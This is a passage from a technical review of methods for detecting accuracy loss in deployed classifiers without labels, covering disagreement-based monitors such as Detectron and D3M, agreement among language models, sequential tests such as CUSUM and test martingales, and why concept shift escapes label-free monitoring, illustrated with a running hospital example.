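Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, and train it briefly on their own task. Copies of the same foundation model may stay so similar after this training that they make the same mistakes on new data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making them differ: random starting weights for the final layer, a different order of the training data, and different random subsets of it. The table gives the mean error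 of the estimates as a percentage of the true value, so an error of 10% means that the estimate for a model with 80% accuracy was off by eight points.

| Task and shift | Final layer | Data order | Data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to corrupted photographs | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions on Wikipedia to questions on Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions on Wikipedia to questions on Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
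| Logical relations between sentences, new text source | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Random final layers did best every time. With the other two methods, the models kept agreeing on the shifted data, so their line stayed close to the diagonal, where deployment agreement equals source agreement. Such a line predicts almost no loss of accuracy. On the image tasks, the agreement rates still followed a straight line closely, so the user could not have detected the problem from R². Models fine-tuned from several foundation models also showed the pattern on language tasks. The language models in the table are very small by current standards, with at most a few hundred million parameters.

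### Searching for a model that disagrees

All these methods rely on disagreement that arises from randomness in training. Another approach is to search for disagreement deliberately, by training a new model to give the right answers on the source data and contradict the deployed model on the deployment inputs. If the search succeeds, the two models perform equally well on the source data but differ on the deployment inputs, so the source data are not enough to determine which is right. If it fails, the source data leave little doubt about the right answers on the deployment inputs.

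*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) turns this idea into a test called Detectron. It trains such classifiers against a small deployment sample and uses their disagreement rate as the test statistic. The same procedure on held-out source inputs shows how much disagreement to expect without a shift. Detectron can work with as few as ten deployment inputs, and *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) recommends it for samples of under 100. But Detectron needs the training data and new training runs for each check.

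Detectron gives an alarm, whereas *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) derives an upper limit on the error. The disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers h and h′ is

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on deployment data − disagreement on source data

A classifier's error is its disagreement with the true labels, which one can treat as the answers of a perfect classifier y*. By definition, then,

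deployment error = source error + Δ(h, y*)

Nobody knows y* on the deployment data, but one can search for a critic h′ that makes Δ(h, h′) as large as possible. If the true labels are no worse for the deployed model than this critic, then

deployment error ≤ source error + Δ(h, h′)

plus a correction for sample size. Suppose the hospital's classifier has a source error of 10%, and a critic disagrees with it about 11% of source patients and 19% of recent ones. The discrepancy is eight points, so the error is at most 18% before the correction. That would not show that accuracy is below the hospital's limit of 88%, but it would also not allow the hospital to rule this out.

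The "almost" in the title refers to the assumption about the true labels. It is plausible because the search chooses the critic to contradict the classifier, whereas the true labels are not chosen that way. The limit also depends on how good the search is. Disagreement is hard to maximise directly, so the search maximises a smoother substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that a poor substitute can underestimate the discrepancy and produce a limit that is too low. If the hospital's search had found a discrepancy of only three points, the hospital would have reported a maximum error of 13%. Failing to find a critic with a large discrepancy is therefore evidence of safety only if the search would have found one that existed.

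### D3M

D3M, the monitor that keeps no training data after deployment, replaces the search with random sampling. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* describes three stages.

In the *train* stage, developers train a neural network whose last layer outputs a probability distribution over logits instead of a single set of logits. The deployed model averages the class probabilities over this distribution and picks the most likely class.

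In the *calibrate* stage, D3M draws m inputs from held-out source data. For each input, it samples a set of logits, converts them to probabilities and draws a random answer from those probabilities. It computes the share of the m answers that differ from the deployed model's, repeats this 5,000 times and keeps the highest share. The highest shares from 1,000 such rounds form a reference distribution of maximum disagreement rates.

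In the *deploy* stage, D3M computes the same maximum for m new inputs and raises an alarm if

maximum disagreement ≥ the (1 − α) quantile of the reference distribution

where α is the intended false alarm rate. If the 90% quantile for samples of 50 patients is 30%, for example, an alarm at α = 10% requires an alternative set of answers that differs for at least 15 of 50 new patients.

D3M draws each answer from the model's own probabilities, so the average disagreement equals one minus the mean confidence unless the user adjusts the probabilities with a temperature. This method takes little compute, but it relies on much the same signal as average confidence. D3M could therefore miss a model that becomes confidently wrong.

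The table compares how often D3M and Detectron detected three shifts known to reduce accuracy, with α = 10%. The heart disease models were trained on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary and tested on data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. The tissue models were tested on detecting cancer in slides from a new hospital.

| Data | Monitor | 10 inputs | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
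| Heart disease | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10.1 | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% | – | – |
| Tissue slides | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% | – | – |

Black-box shift detection, a version of MMD and a classifier two-sample test each detected the shift in CIFAR-10.1 at most 12% of the time with 50 images. On the heart disease data, however, the classifier two-sample test detected the shift 98% of the time with 50 patients, more often than either disagreement method.

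D3M's results also varied greatly between training runs. With 20 heart patients, the detection rate averaged 25% with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, so a hospital that trained one monitor could get a good one or a useless one. The published averages are also favourable to D3M in two ways. First, they include only runs whose false alarm rate on fresh source data was below 10%, a check that a hospital could also apply before deployment. Second, the researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected the shift being tested, which a hospital cannot do for a shift it has not yet encountered.

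The evidence on harmless shifts comes from a model that predicted death within 14 days, tested on the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. Its performance barely fell between 2018 and 2021, and D3M raised few alarms at α = 5%. In another test, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, and its performance fell clearly as the share of patients over 85 in the test data grew. D3M detected this change about as well as the best competing methods.

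The theory behind D3M covers an idealised version that searches all models with a low source error. It assumes that the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, which excludes concept shift. Under that assumption, if the search includes the true rule, a loss of accuracy implies that some well-performing model disagrees more with the deployed model on the new inputs, because the true rule does. The proof of the reverse inference, from disagreement to lost accuracy, requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, and ε is the source error. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. Disagreement between two models is one such event, so its probability cannot rise by more than κ, and the condition cannot hold if the inputs have changed.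 The proof therefore does not show that an alarm means lost accuracy.

Under the guarantee against false alarms, a shift counts as harmless only if no model with a low source error disagrees with the deployed model more on the new inputs than on the source data. An alarm can therefore count as correct even if the deployed model gets the new inputs right. According to the theory, D3M also misses a harmful shift, however many inputs it receives, if the alternative models can disagree with the deployed one as much on the source data as on the new data. In that case, the maximum disagreement does not rise. This is less likely with a more accurate deployed model, which leaves less room for disagreement on the source data.

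### When models make the same mistakes

With two classes, one can calculate exactly how shared errors affect disagreement. If the two models are wrong about shares e₁ and e₂ of the inputs, and both are wrong about a share s, then

disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2s

Suppose two models are each wrong on 12% of patients. They disagree on 12% of patients only if they share half of their errors. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 21%, and if their errors were identical, they would never disagree. A shift can change this overlap as well as the error rate. If each model's error rate rises to 30% and they share nine tenths of their errors, disagreement falls to 6%, and a hospital that relied on disagreement would conclude that its classifier had improved.

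A shift is likely to produce shared errors when it affects something all the models learned in the same way. After the Mayo Clinic changed a laboratory code, any model trained on the old records could have misread a missing troponin result, so training ten more models on those records would not have helped.

### Agreement between language models

Developers of language models often treat agreement as a sign of correctness. They ask a model the same question many times and trust the most common answer, or have several models judge a piece of work. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited this practice using 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The participants asked each question 50 times, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions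 with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

Agreement was a weak sign of correctness. Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In the table, which gives results for GPQA, "high agreement" means that at least 80% of a model's answers to a question were the same.

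| Model | Majority answer correct | Questions with high agreement | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than the mini version. On average, 89% of its answers to a question were the same, so two random answers would differ at most about 21% of the time. Its majority answer was wrong 52% of the time, so generalized disagreement equality would have greatly underestimated its error.

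For 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked. Part of the agreement seems to come from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, the mini model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions.

These results mostly concern one model's agreement with itself. A smaller check compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases (67%), compared with the 31% expected if their wrong answers were unrelated. The figures were 10 of 14 (71%) against an expected 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 6 of 12 (50%) against an expected 27% for Claude Opus 4.7, though the difference for Opus is not statistically significant. Some of these questions may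 have a wrong answer key, which would make correct models appear to share an error. Even so, the check suggests that errors by models from different companies are not independent. The exact percentages may not apply to newer models or to open-ended tasks.

### A foundation model as a second opinion

Models trained on the same data may share errors that a model trained on different data could reveal. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose FRAP, a method that checks an image classifier against CLIP or SigLIP, two foundation models that match images with text descriptions.

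FRAP first adjusts the foundation model's temperature on the unlabelled deployment images to bring its probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's. It then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and uses the result as a substitute for the true label. Suppose the classifier gives a picture a 90% probability of showing a dog and 10% of showing a cat, while the foundation model gives 40% and 60%. The weights are 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 for the classifier and 0.6/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.4 for the foundation model, so the combined probability of a dog is 70%. The picture's score is the sum over classes of the classifier's probability times the combined probability, here 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. If both models had given 90% for a dog, the score would have been 0.82. As in ATC, a threshold set on labelled source data converts the scores into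 an estimated error rate.

The table gives the mean estimation error over 18 sets of shifted images. COTT, the best earlier method, matches the classifier's outputs to the class frequencies in the source data.

| Method | Mean estimation error (points) |
|---|---|
| Generalized disagreement equality | 14.87 |
| CLIP's answers used as labels | 10.32 |
| ATC | 8.45 |
| FRAP with random probabilities in place of a foundation model | 8.10 |
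| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.32 |
| COTT | 6.72 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 |

FRAP with CLIP had the lowest average error, but its lead over COTT was small, and it was the best method on only 6 of the 18 sets. Its error ranged from 2.1 points on new photographs of CIFAR-10 objects to 12.4 on handwritten digits, where average confidence was off by only 2.0. Using CLIP instead of random probabilities reduced FRAP's error by only 1.6 points, which suggests that much of its accuracy comes from the classifier's own outputs and the threshold.

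The foundation model is also not a fully independent check, because FRAP adjusts it to the classifier's confidence and then includes the classifier's own probabilities in the substitute label. Li, Zhao and colleagues note that the method works less well where the foundation model generalises poorly, and they leave open how to choose a suitable one. They tested only images, mostly of everyday objects, so a hospital could not assume that a general model would detect a classifier's errors on patient records. The hospital could test this with a small sample of true labels, which it could also use to correct for the foundation model's mistakes.

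## Monitoring a stream with controlled false alarms

A hospital that runs a test or estimates accuracy on each week's batch of data gets 52 results a year, and each one could be a false alarm.

### Why repeated tests fail

Independent weekly tests at the 5% level have a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of raising at least one false alarm in a year, and a 99.5% chance in two years. The chance of a false alarm also grows with repeated use of D3M, because its intended false alarm rate covers a single batch.

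If the tests share data, they are not independent and this formula no longer applies. Cobb and Van Looveren note that when a window moves forward one record at a time, consecutive tests use almost the same data. In their simulations, the detectors lost power and false alarm rates were orders of magnitude below the nominal limit, so users would not know the true rate. But a low rate per test can still add up. *Who Drifted* (2026) monitored language models that grade other models' answers. Testing a rolling window against a baseline at the 5% level after every observation raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one data set and 67% in another.

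A Bonferroni correction for 52 tests would lower the weekly level to about 0.1%, but the hospital would have to fix the number of tests in advance. For monitoring without an end date, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, consider giving test number i a level of 6δ/(π²i²), so that the levels add up to δ over infinitely many tests. With δ = 5%, the test in week 52 would need a p-value of about 0.001% or lower to raise an alarm. The correction is needlessly strict because it ignores the overlap between the tests' data.

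### Two ways to limit false alarms

A monitor can control the average time between false alarms or the probability of ever raising one.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart controls the average time. Suppose the hospital obtains labels for 200 patients a week and the classifier's usual error rate is 10%. Let z_t be the error rate in week t minus 10%, divided by its standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. Start with S₀ = 0 and update the sum every week:

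S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The chart raises an alarm when S_t reaches h. The allowance k absorbs ordinary variation, and the minimum of zero prevents good weeks from cancelling out later bad ones. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, is about 336 weeks. If the error rate rises to 12.1%, the alarm comes after about eight weeks on average. A false alarm will eventually happen, and the chance of one in the first year is roughly 14%.

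A test martingale controls the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe it as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the error rate is at most ε. The bettor starts with M₀ = 1 and updates this amount after each labelled patient:

M_t = M_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε))

Here z_t is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right. The stake λ_t lies between 0 and 1/ε, and the bettor must choose it before seeing the outcome. If the error rate is at most ε, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so no choice of stakes makes the money grow on average. Ville's inequality then gives

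P(M_t ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ

An alarm at M_t = 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being raised falsely, however long the monitor runs.

With ε = 12% and a stake of 2, each mistake multiplies the money by 2.76 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.76. If the true error rate is 30%, the money typically reaches 20 after about 27 patients. If the true error rate is 14%, a stake of 2 is too high and the money shrinks. The best stake is then about 0.19, and even with that stake an alarm typically takes about 1,700 patients.

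The same bets can produce a confidence sequence, which is a series of confidence intervals, one for each step. The hospital runs a separate bet against every possible error rate m and rejects each m whose bet reaches 1/δ. The smallest remaining m is the lower bound L_t. The intervals in a 95% confidence sequence have at least a 95% chance of all containing the true value, so the hospital can check the sequence daily and stop whenever it likes. An ordinary 95% interval is narrower but is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance.

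These bets assume a constant error rate. If it drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas instead bound the running risk, the model's expected error averaged over all time steps since deployment. Each new outcome updates the average observed error z̄_t and a measure of variation V_t:

V_t = V_{t−1} + (z_t − z̄_{t−1})²

L_t = z̄_t − u(V_t)/t

The function u grows more slowly than t, so the margin u(V_t)/t shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

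### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale bets against the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. It works as follows:

1. Give each record a score for how typical it is, such as minus the size of the model's error.
2. Compute p_t, the share of records so far with a lower score than the new one, breaking ties at random.
3. Update the money, for example by M_t = M_{t−1} × 0.5/√p_t, and raise an alarm at 1/δ.

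A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, and one of 0.81 multiplies it by 0.56. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average multiplier is 1, so Ville's inequality applies.

The score can be computed with or without labels, but the alarm signals any change in the data, whether or not it is harmful. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which used labels, the martingales detected only sharp drift consistently. Their results were similar for slow harmful and slow harmless drift. The martingales also failed to detect a harmful shift present from the start of deployment, because every record then came from the same shifted distribution. Weighted versions can allow for some covariate shift.

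Real data can also violate exchangeability in ways unrelated to harm. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used such a monitor to control updates to forecasting systems on five data streams, including electricity, traffic and weather. At a 5% false alarm rate, at most about 7 of the 135 runs on uncontaminated data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial exchangeable scores, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

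Some alarms on the real streams may have reflected genuine changes. But when the scores came from the full forecasting system, which updated itself as it ran, the monitor also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift. CUSUM-type detectors applied to the p-values from the real streams also raised alarms in all 135 runs. In one weather run, the system's automatic response to false alarms made a spike in forecast error about 12 times larger. Han and Qu recommend running the monitor, exactly as deployed, on data without drift and reporting how often it raises an alarm.

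### Tracking the error rate with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a tracker that raises an alarm only for harmful shifts. It computes an upper confidence bound U on the source error once, from labelled test data, and updates the lower bound L_t on the running risk as labels arrive. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U + tolerance

Suppose the running risk never exceeds the source error plus the tolerance. A false alarm then requires at least one of the bounds to be wrong: either L_t is above the true running risk at some point, or U is below the true source error. If these events have probabilities of at most δ_deployment and δ_source, then

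P(any false alarm) ≤ δ_deployment + δ_source

Allowing 2.5% for each gives a total of 5%. The proof holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, but the bound on the running risk requires independent records and a loss with fixed limits, such as 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

Uncertainty in the source error permanently reduces the tracker's sensitivity. If the hospital measured a 10% error on 1,000 patients, a standard Hoeffding bound gives U = 14.3%. With a tolerance of two points, the tracker raises an alarm only when L_t exceeds 16.3%, so a true error of 15% would probably never trigger one. Testing on 10,000 patients would reduce U to 11.4%. The hospital could also avoid the uncertainty in U by comparing L_t directly with its fixed limit of 12%.

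In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a digit classifier altered images and set the tolerance at ten percentage points. Of these alterations, only moving the digits sideways or up and down consistently set off the alarm, although people would probably see it as the least harmful change.

Related trackers can follow other measures of performance. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors whether a credit model's risk scores still distinguish good loans from bad ones. Its tracker takes each month's number of defaults as given, so a recession that multiplied every borrower's odds of default by the same factor would not trigger an alarm.

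All these trackers need labels, so a lender whose labels take nine months to arrive would receive the alarm at least nine months late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of labels with model predictions.

### Tracking errors without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing labels with predictions of the model's errors. Their method has three steps:

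1. Train a second model, the error predictor, on labelled source data to estimate how large the deployed model's error will be on each input.
2. On other labelled source data, choose a threshold that separates high true errors from low ones, and another above which a predicted error counts as high. The monitor flags inputs above the threshold for predicted error. Power is the share of high-error inputs that it flags, and the false discovery proportion is the share of flagged inputs whose true error is low. Among the pairs of thresholds with a false discovery proportion below 20%, take the pair with the most power.
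3. In deployment, track the share of inputs that the monitor flags.

Suppose the hospital's classifier is wrong about 100 of 1,000 source patients. The monitor flags 80 patients, and the classifier is wrong about 68 of them. Power is 68%, the false discovery proportion is 12/80 = 15%, and 1.2% of all patients are flagged although the classifier is right about them. If that share does not grow in deployment, then

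current error ≥ share flagged now − 1.2%

before the margins for sampling error. If the monitor now flags 14% of patients, the classifier must be wrong about at least 12.8%.

A strict version of the test compares this lower bound with the total source error of 10%. Even with unlimited data, it cannot raise an alarm until the share of flagged patients exceeds 11.2%, because the bound leaves out errors the predictor misses. A more sensitive version compares the bound with the 6.8% of source patients who were both flagged and misclassified, so it can raise an alarm once the flagged share exceeds 8%. But its guarantee covers only the errors the predictor catches, and those errors could become more common while the total error stays the same.

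The error predictor can be inaccurate as long as it ranks most high-error inputs above low-error ones. Amoukou and colleagues tested this on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and health records. They removed most or all of the training data for certain groups, then gradually reintroduced those groups in deployment. The predictors' R² on source data was consistently below 0.3, but the method still flagged 40% to 90% of high-error inputs in deployment. The false discovery proportion was almost always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

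The table compares the sensitive version with a simpler monitor that tracks the mean predicted error. In the census test, a separate model for each US state predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and the researchers applied each model to other states and years.

| Data | Monitor | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four data sets, artificial shifts | Share flagged | 83% | 11% |
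| | Mean predicted error | 67% | 41% |
| US census, other states and years | Share flagged | 48% | 1.9% |
| | Mean predicted error | 1% | 19% |

Tracking the flagged share clearly worked better, but it still missed about half of the harmful census shifts. The harmful shifts included very small ones because the researchers set the tolerance at zero. On average, the alarms came about 430 observations after the shift began. An artificial shift counted as harmful if the same monitor would have raised an alarm when given the true errors. By that standard, 2,971 of the 7,273 shifts were harmful for the flagged share but only 1,218 for the mean error, so the two results are not fully comparable.

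Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with Detectron on health records. With the largest deployment sample, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 74% of harmful shifts, and 4% of its alarms were false. Like D3M, Detectron can raise an alarm even if the deployed model's predictions on the new inputs are correct.

### The assumption behind the guarantee

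The false alarm guarantee requires that the share of inputs flagged despite a low error, averaged since deployment, never exceeds its level on the source data. Suppose the hospital starts admitting patients who resemble those its classifier used to get wrong, but the classifier gets them right because their records are clearer. The share of patients flagged could rise from 8% to 14% while the true error stayed at 10%. The monitor would then calculate a lower bound of 12.8% on the error and could raise a false alarm.

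The assumption can also fail when the alarm is correct. If the share of patients who are flagged doubles and the classifier still classifies 15% of them correctly, the share who are flagged but correctly classified rises from 1.2% to 2.4%. This violates the assumption, but the error has also risen.

When Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption with labels, it held in only about half of their shifts. In the others, the excess was often less than one percentage point. Subtracting the excess from the lower bound would restore the guarantee, but measuring it requires labels from deployment. Even a small excess could matter as data accumulate, because the margins for sampling error in deployment narrow.

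The assumption also does not prevent missed detections. If the classifier starts making mistakes on inputs that the error predictor scores as easy, the flagged share does not rise.

### Models that adapt during use

Some models update their own parameters on the unlabelled inputs they receive, for example to become more confident about them. This test-time adaptation can help with shifted data, but it can also make a model collapse and give almost every input the same answer. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends label-free tracking to such models. Its monitor flags inputs on which the model has low confidence, so it needs no separate error predictor. After every update, the monitor runs the adapted model on labelled source data to choose a new confidence threshold.

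This method rests on a weaker assumption, under which the share of inputs that are flagged but correctly classified can exceed its source level by up to the share of inputs that are misclassified but not flagged. In the hospital example, if the monitor fails to flag errors on 3.2% of patients, up to 4.4% of patients can be flagged but correctly classified, instead of 1.2%.

The researchers set a tolerance of five percentage points and a total false alarm rate of 20%, which is high for a system where each alarm is expensive. On photographs with severe noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method. It raised none on unaltered photographs, or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. When the researchers deliberately made a model collapse, the monitor raised an alarm soon after. It probably detected the collapse because the model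 also failed on the labelled source data, so the new threshold flagged almost everything.

For adaptation methods that changed only a model's last layer, the monitor missed severe shifts until Schirmer and colleagues replaced confidence with each input's distance from the model's typical example of a class. The weaker assumption held in nearly all of their tests on adapting models, whereas the one used by Amoukou and colleagues failed in nearly all of them. A user still needs labels from deployment to check either assumption.

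### Detection delay

Averaging over all past time makes a monitor slower the longer a model has worked well. Suppose the hospital's classifier has an error rate of 10% for T weeks, which then jumps to 20%. After n more weeks, the running risk is

(10T + 20n)/(T + n) percent

It exceeds 12% only when n is greater than T/4. This takes one week if the jump comes after four weeks, 13 weeks if it comes after a year, and 26 weeks if it comes after two years. Even with immediate labels, a tracker using the 12% limit would need longer still to allow for sampling error.

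Timans and colleagues instead test whether the error rate exceeds the limit at any individual time step. Their test needs labels but does not require independent records. It can still be slow to raise an alarm after a long period of low error, because the bettor must first win back the money lost during that period. They reduce the losses by choosing each stake from earlier errors and betting nothing while the average of those errors is below the limit. The average may then take a long time to rise, so they also use a sliding window of recent outcomes. A shorter window reduces the delay but makes false alarms more likely. In their experiments on outlier detection, satellite images and ship turbines, comparing the average observed error with the limit caused false alarms. The betting test had the shortest delays among the methods with a false alarm guarantee.

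Another solution is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. According to Podkopaev and Ramdas, the average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ steps. With δ = 5%, this guarantees an average of only 20 patients before a false alarm, so the hospital would need a much smaller δ. The table shows roughly how many patients it takes to detect a jump in the error rate from 10% to 30%, with a limit of 12% and a fixed stake of 2.

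| Patients before the jump | One test since deployment, alarm at 20 | New test at every patient, alarm at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 82 |
| 100 | 156 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 1,320 | 82 |

The single test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The restarted tests will probably raise one eventually, but that will take at least 10,000 patients on average. Schirmer and colleagues suggest this kind of control for applications where late detection is much worse than a false alarm.

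## Why concept shift escapes unlabelled monitoring

Suppose a model predicts an illness from a single blood value, which is high for half of the patients and low for the rest. It predicts illness when the value is high and no illness when it is low, and it is right for 90% of the patients in each half. Then doctors start treating many of the patients with high values, and the model is right for only 60% of the patients in that half. Its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75%.

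Without labels, nothing appears to have changed. Half of the values are still high, and the model still predicts yes for half of the patients with the same confidence. A second model trained on the old data agrees with the first as often as before. If the first model was calibrated on the source data, the accuracy estimated from its average confidence is still 90%. The upper limit on error obtained by searching for a critic is still 10% before the correction for sample size, although the true error is 25%.

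Every label-free monitor computes its result from the new inputs, models' predictions on them, and stored source data. The predictions depend on the inputs, so if concept shift leaves the input distribution unchanged, the distribution of the monitor's result is unchanged too. The monitor therefore raises an alarm as often as it would without a shift. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it has a 5% chance of detecting the loss of accuracy, whether it receives a hundred records or a million. Combining several monitors does not help, because the combination uses the same data.

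Hinder and colleagues define both kinds of shift in terms of time. Under covariate shift, the inputs depend on when they were collected, while under concept shift, the label depends on the collection time even when the input is known. Testing for concept shift therefore requires inputs, times and labels, but a label-free monitor has only inputs and times.

Concept shift does not always reduce accuracy. If the correct answer became yes for 80% of patients with high values and no for all patients with low values, accuracy would still be 90%. A label-free monitor could not distinguish this case from the one in which accuracy falls to 75%.

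### When unlabelled data determine accuracy

Without deployment labels, more data would not solve the problem. Even an unlimited amount would give a hospital only the source distribution of inputs and labels and the deployment distribution of inputs. Accuracy is *identifiable* if this knowledge, together with the hospital's assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible value. Garg and colleagues proved that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the same knowledge and assumptions leave only one possible P(Y|X) in deployment.

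With two classes, the reasoning is short. If f(x) is the classifier's answer to input x, then

accuracy = Σ q(x) P(Y = f(x) | x)

where q(x) is again the frequency of x in deployment. If the hospital knows P(Y|X), it can calculate this sum. Now suppose that two versions, P₁ and P₂, both fit everything the hospital knows but differ for some deployment inputs. Take a classifier that answers yes wherever P₁(yes|x) is greater than P₂(yes|x), and no everywhere else. Its accuracy is higher under P₁ than under P₂ by

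Σ q(x) |P₁(yes|x) − P₂(yes|x)|

which is greater than zero, so the hospital's knowledge fits two different accuracies. The blood test model is such a classifier. The two versions give patients with high values a 90% or a 60% chance of being ill, and the accuracies differ by 0.5 × 30 = 15 points.

Anyone who knows P(Y|X) in deployment can build the best possible classifier by choosing the most likely label for each input. Garg and colleagues conclude that, in general, estimating the accuracy of arbitrary classifiers is as hard as finding the best one.

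The theorem does not rule out estimating accuracy from an assumption about one particular classifier. If the hospital knew that its classifier was calibrated in deployment, it could use average confidence to estimate accuracy, even though P(Y|X) remained unknown for individual patients. But the hospital cannot check calibration without labels, as Kirsch and Gal objected. An estimate can still be accurate if the assumption behind it happens to hold.

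### Two explanations for the same data

Even if the hospital rules out arbitrary changes, it may not know which kind of shift it faces. Suppose that half of the source patients are ill, and that the blood value is high for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. A model that predicts illness whenever the value is high is right for 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80% of these patients. The value is high for 60% of patients in the source data and 78% in deployment.

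Under covariate shift, the risk at each blood value is the same as before. Yes is right for 75% of patients with high values and no for 87.5% of those with low ones, so accuracy is

0.78 × 75% + 0.22 × 87.5% = 77.75%

Under label shift, ill and healthy patients have the same blood values as before, but the share s of ill patients has changed. Solving 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.78 gives s = 0.8, and accuracy is

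0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

| | Source | If covariate shift | If label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood values | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Ill patients | 50% | 61% | 80% |
| Yes is right for high values | 75% | 75% | 92% |
| No is right for low values | 87.5% | 87.5% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 77.75% | 86% |

The hospital can observe only the top row of the deployment columns, which is the same under both explanations. Accuracy has fallen by about two points under one explanation and risen by six under the other. Averaging the two estimates would give about 82%, which is wrong in both cases. Garg and colleagues give a similar example, in which the proportions of two overlapping bell curves change, and show that every classifier's error differs between the two explanations. A method that estimates accuracy correctly under one kind of shift must therefore be wrong under the other.

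Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. In this example, label shift can produce any share of high values from 30% to 90%, so a share of 95% would mean that something else had changed. Covariate shift can produce any share, so unlabelled data can't rule it out unless they include inputs that never occurred in the source data. Outside knowledge can help to choose between the two explanations. Label shift is more plausible if the hospital knows of an outbreak in the town, and covariate shift is more plausible if it has just taken over another clinic's patients. But both shifts could also occur at once, possibly with concept shift as well.

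### Experiments with altered labels

Solozobov tested four label-free monitors on 1.37 million loans that Lending Club issued from 2008 to 2018. A simple credit model trained on the 2008 loans scored the later ones. The monitors tracked the PSI of the features, the PSI of the scores, the entropy of the predictions, and the distribution of confidence. Solozobov then flipped the recorded outcomes of 3% of the 2009 loans, and of a growing share in later years, up to 25% from 2013 onwards. The flips did not change any monitor's reading in any year, although flipping a quarter of the outcomes at random would reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to 65%.

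In another version of the experiment, Solozobov added noise to three features, including income. The noise changed the monitors' readings, but flipping up to 20% of the outcomes as well did not change them any further.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a companion experiment on 590,540 online card payments, in which more and more frauds were relabelled as genuine until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2%. A health score combining three label-free monitors ended at 0.294, the same as on the unaltered data. A version of the score that used the labels ended at 0.008, compared with 0.167 on the unaltered data. The relabelling also changed the class frequencies, so this was not a pure concept shift.

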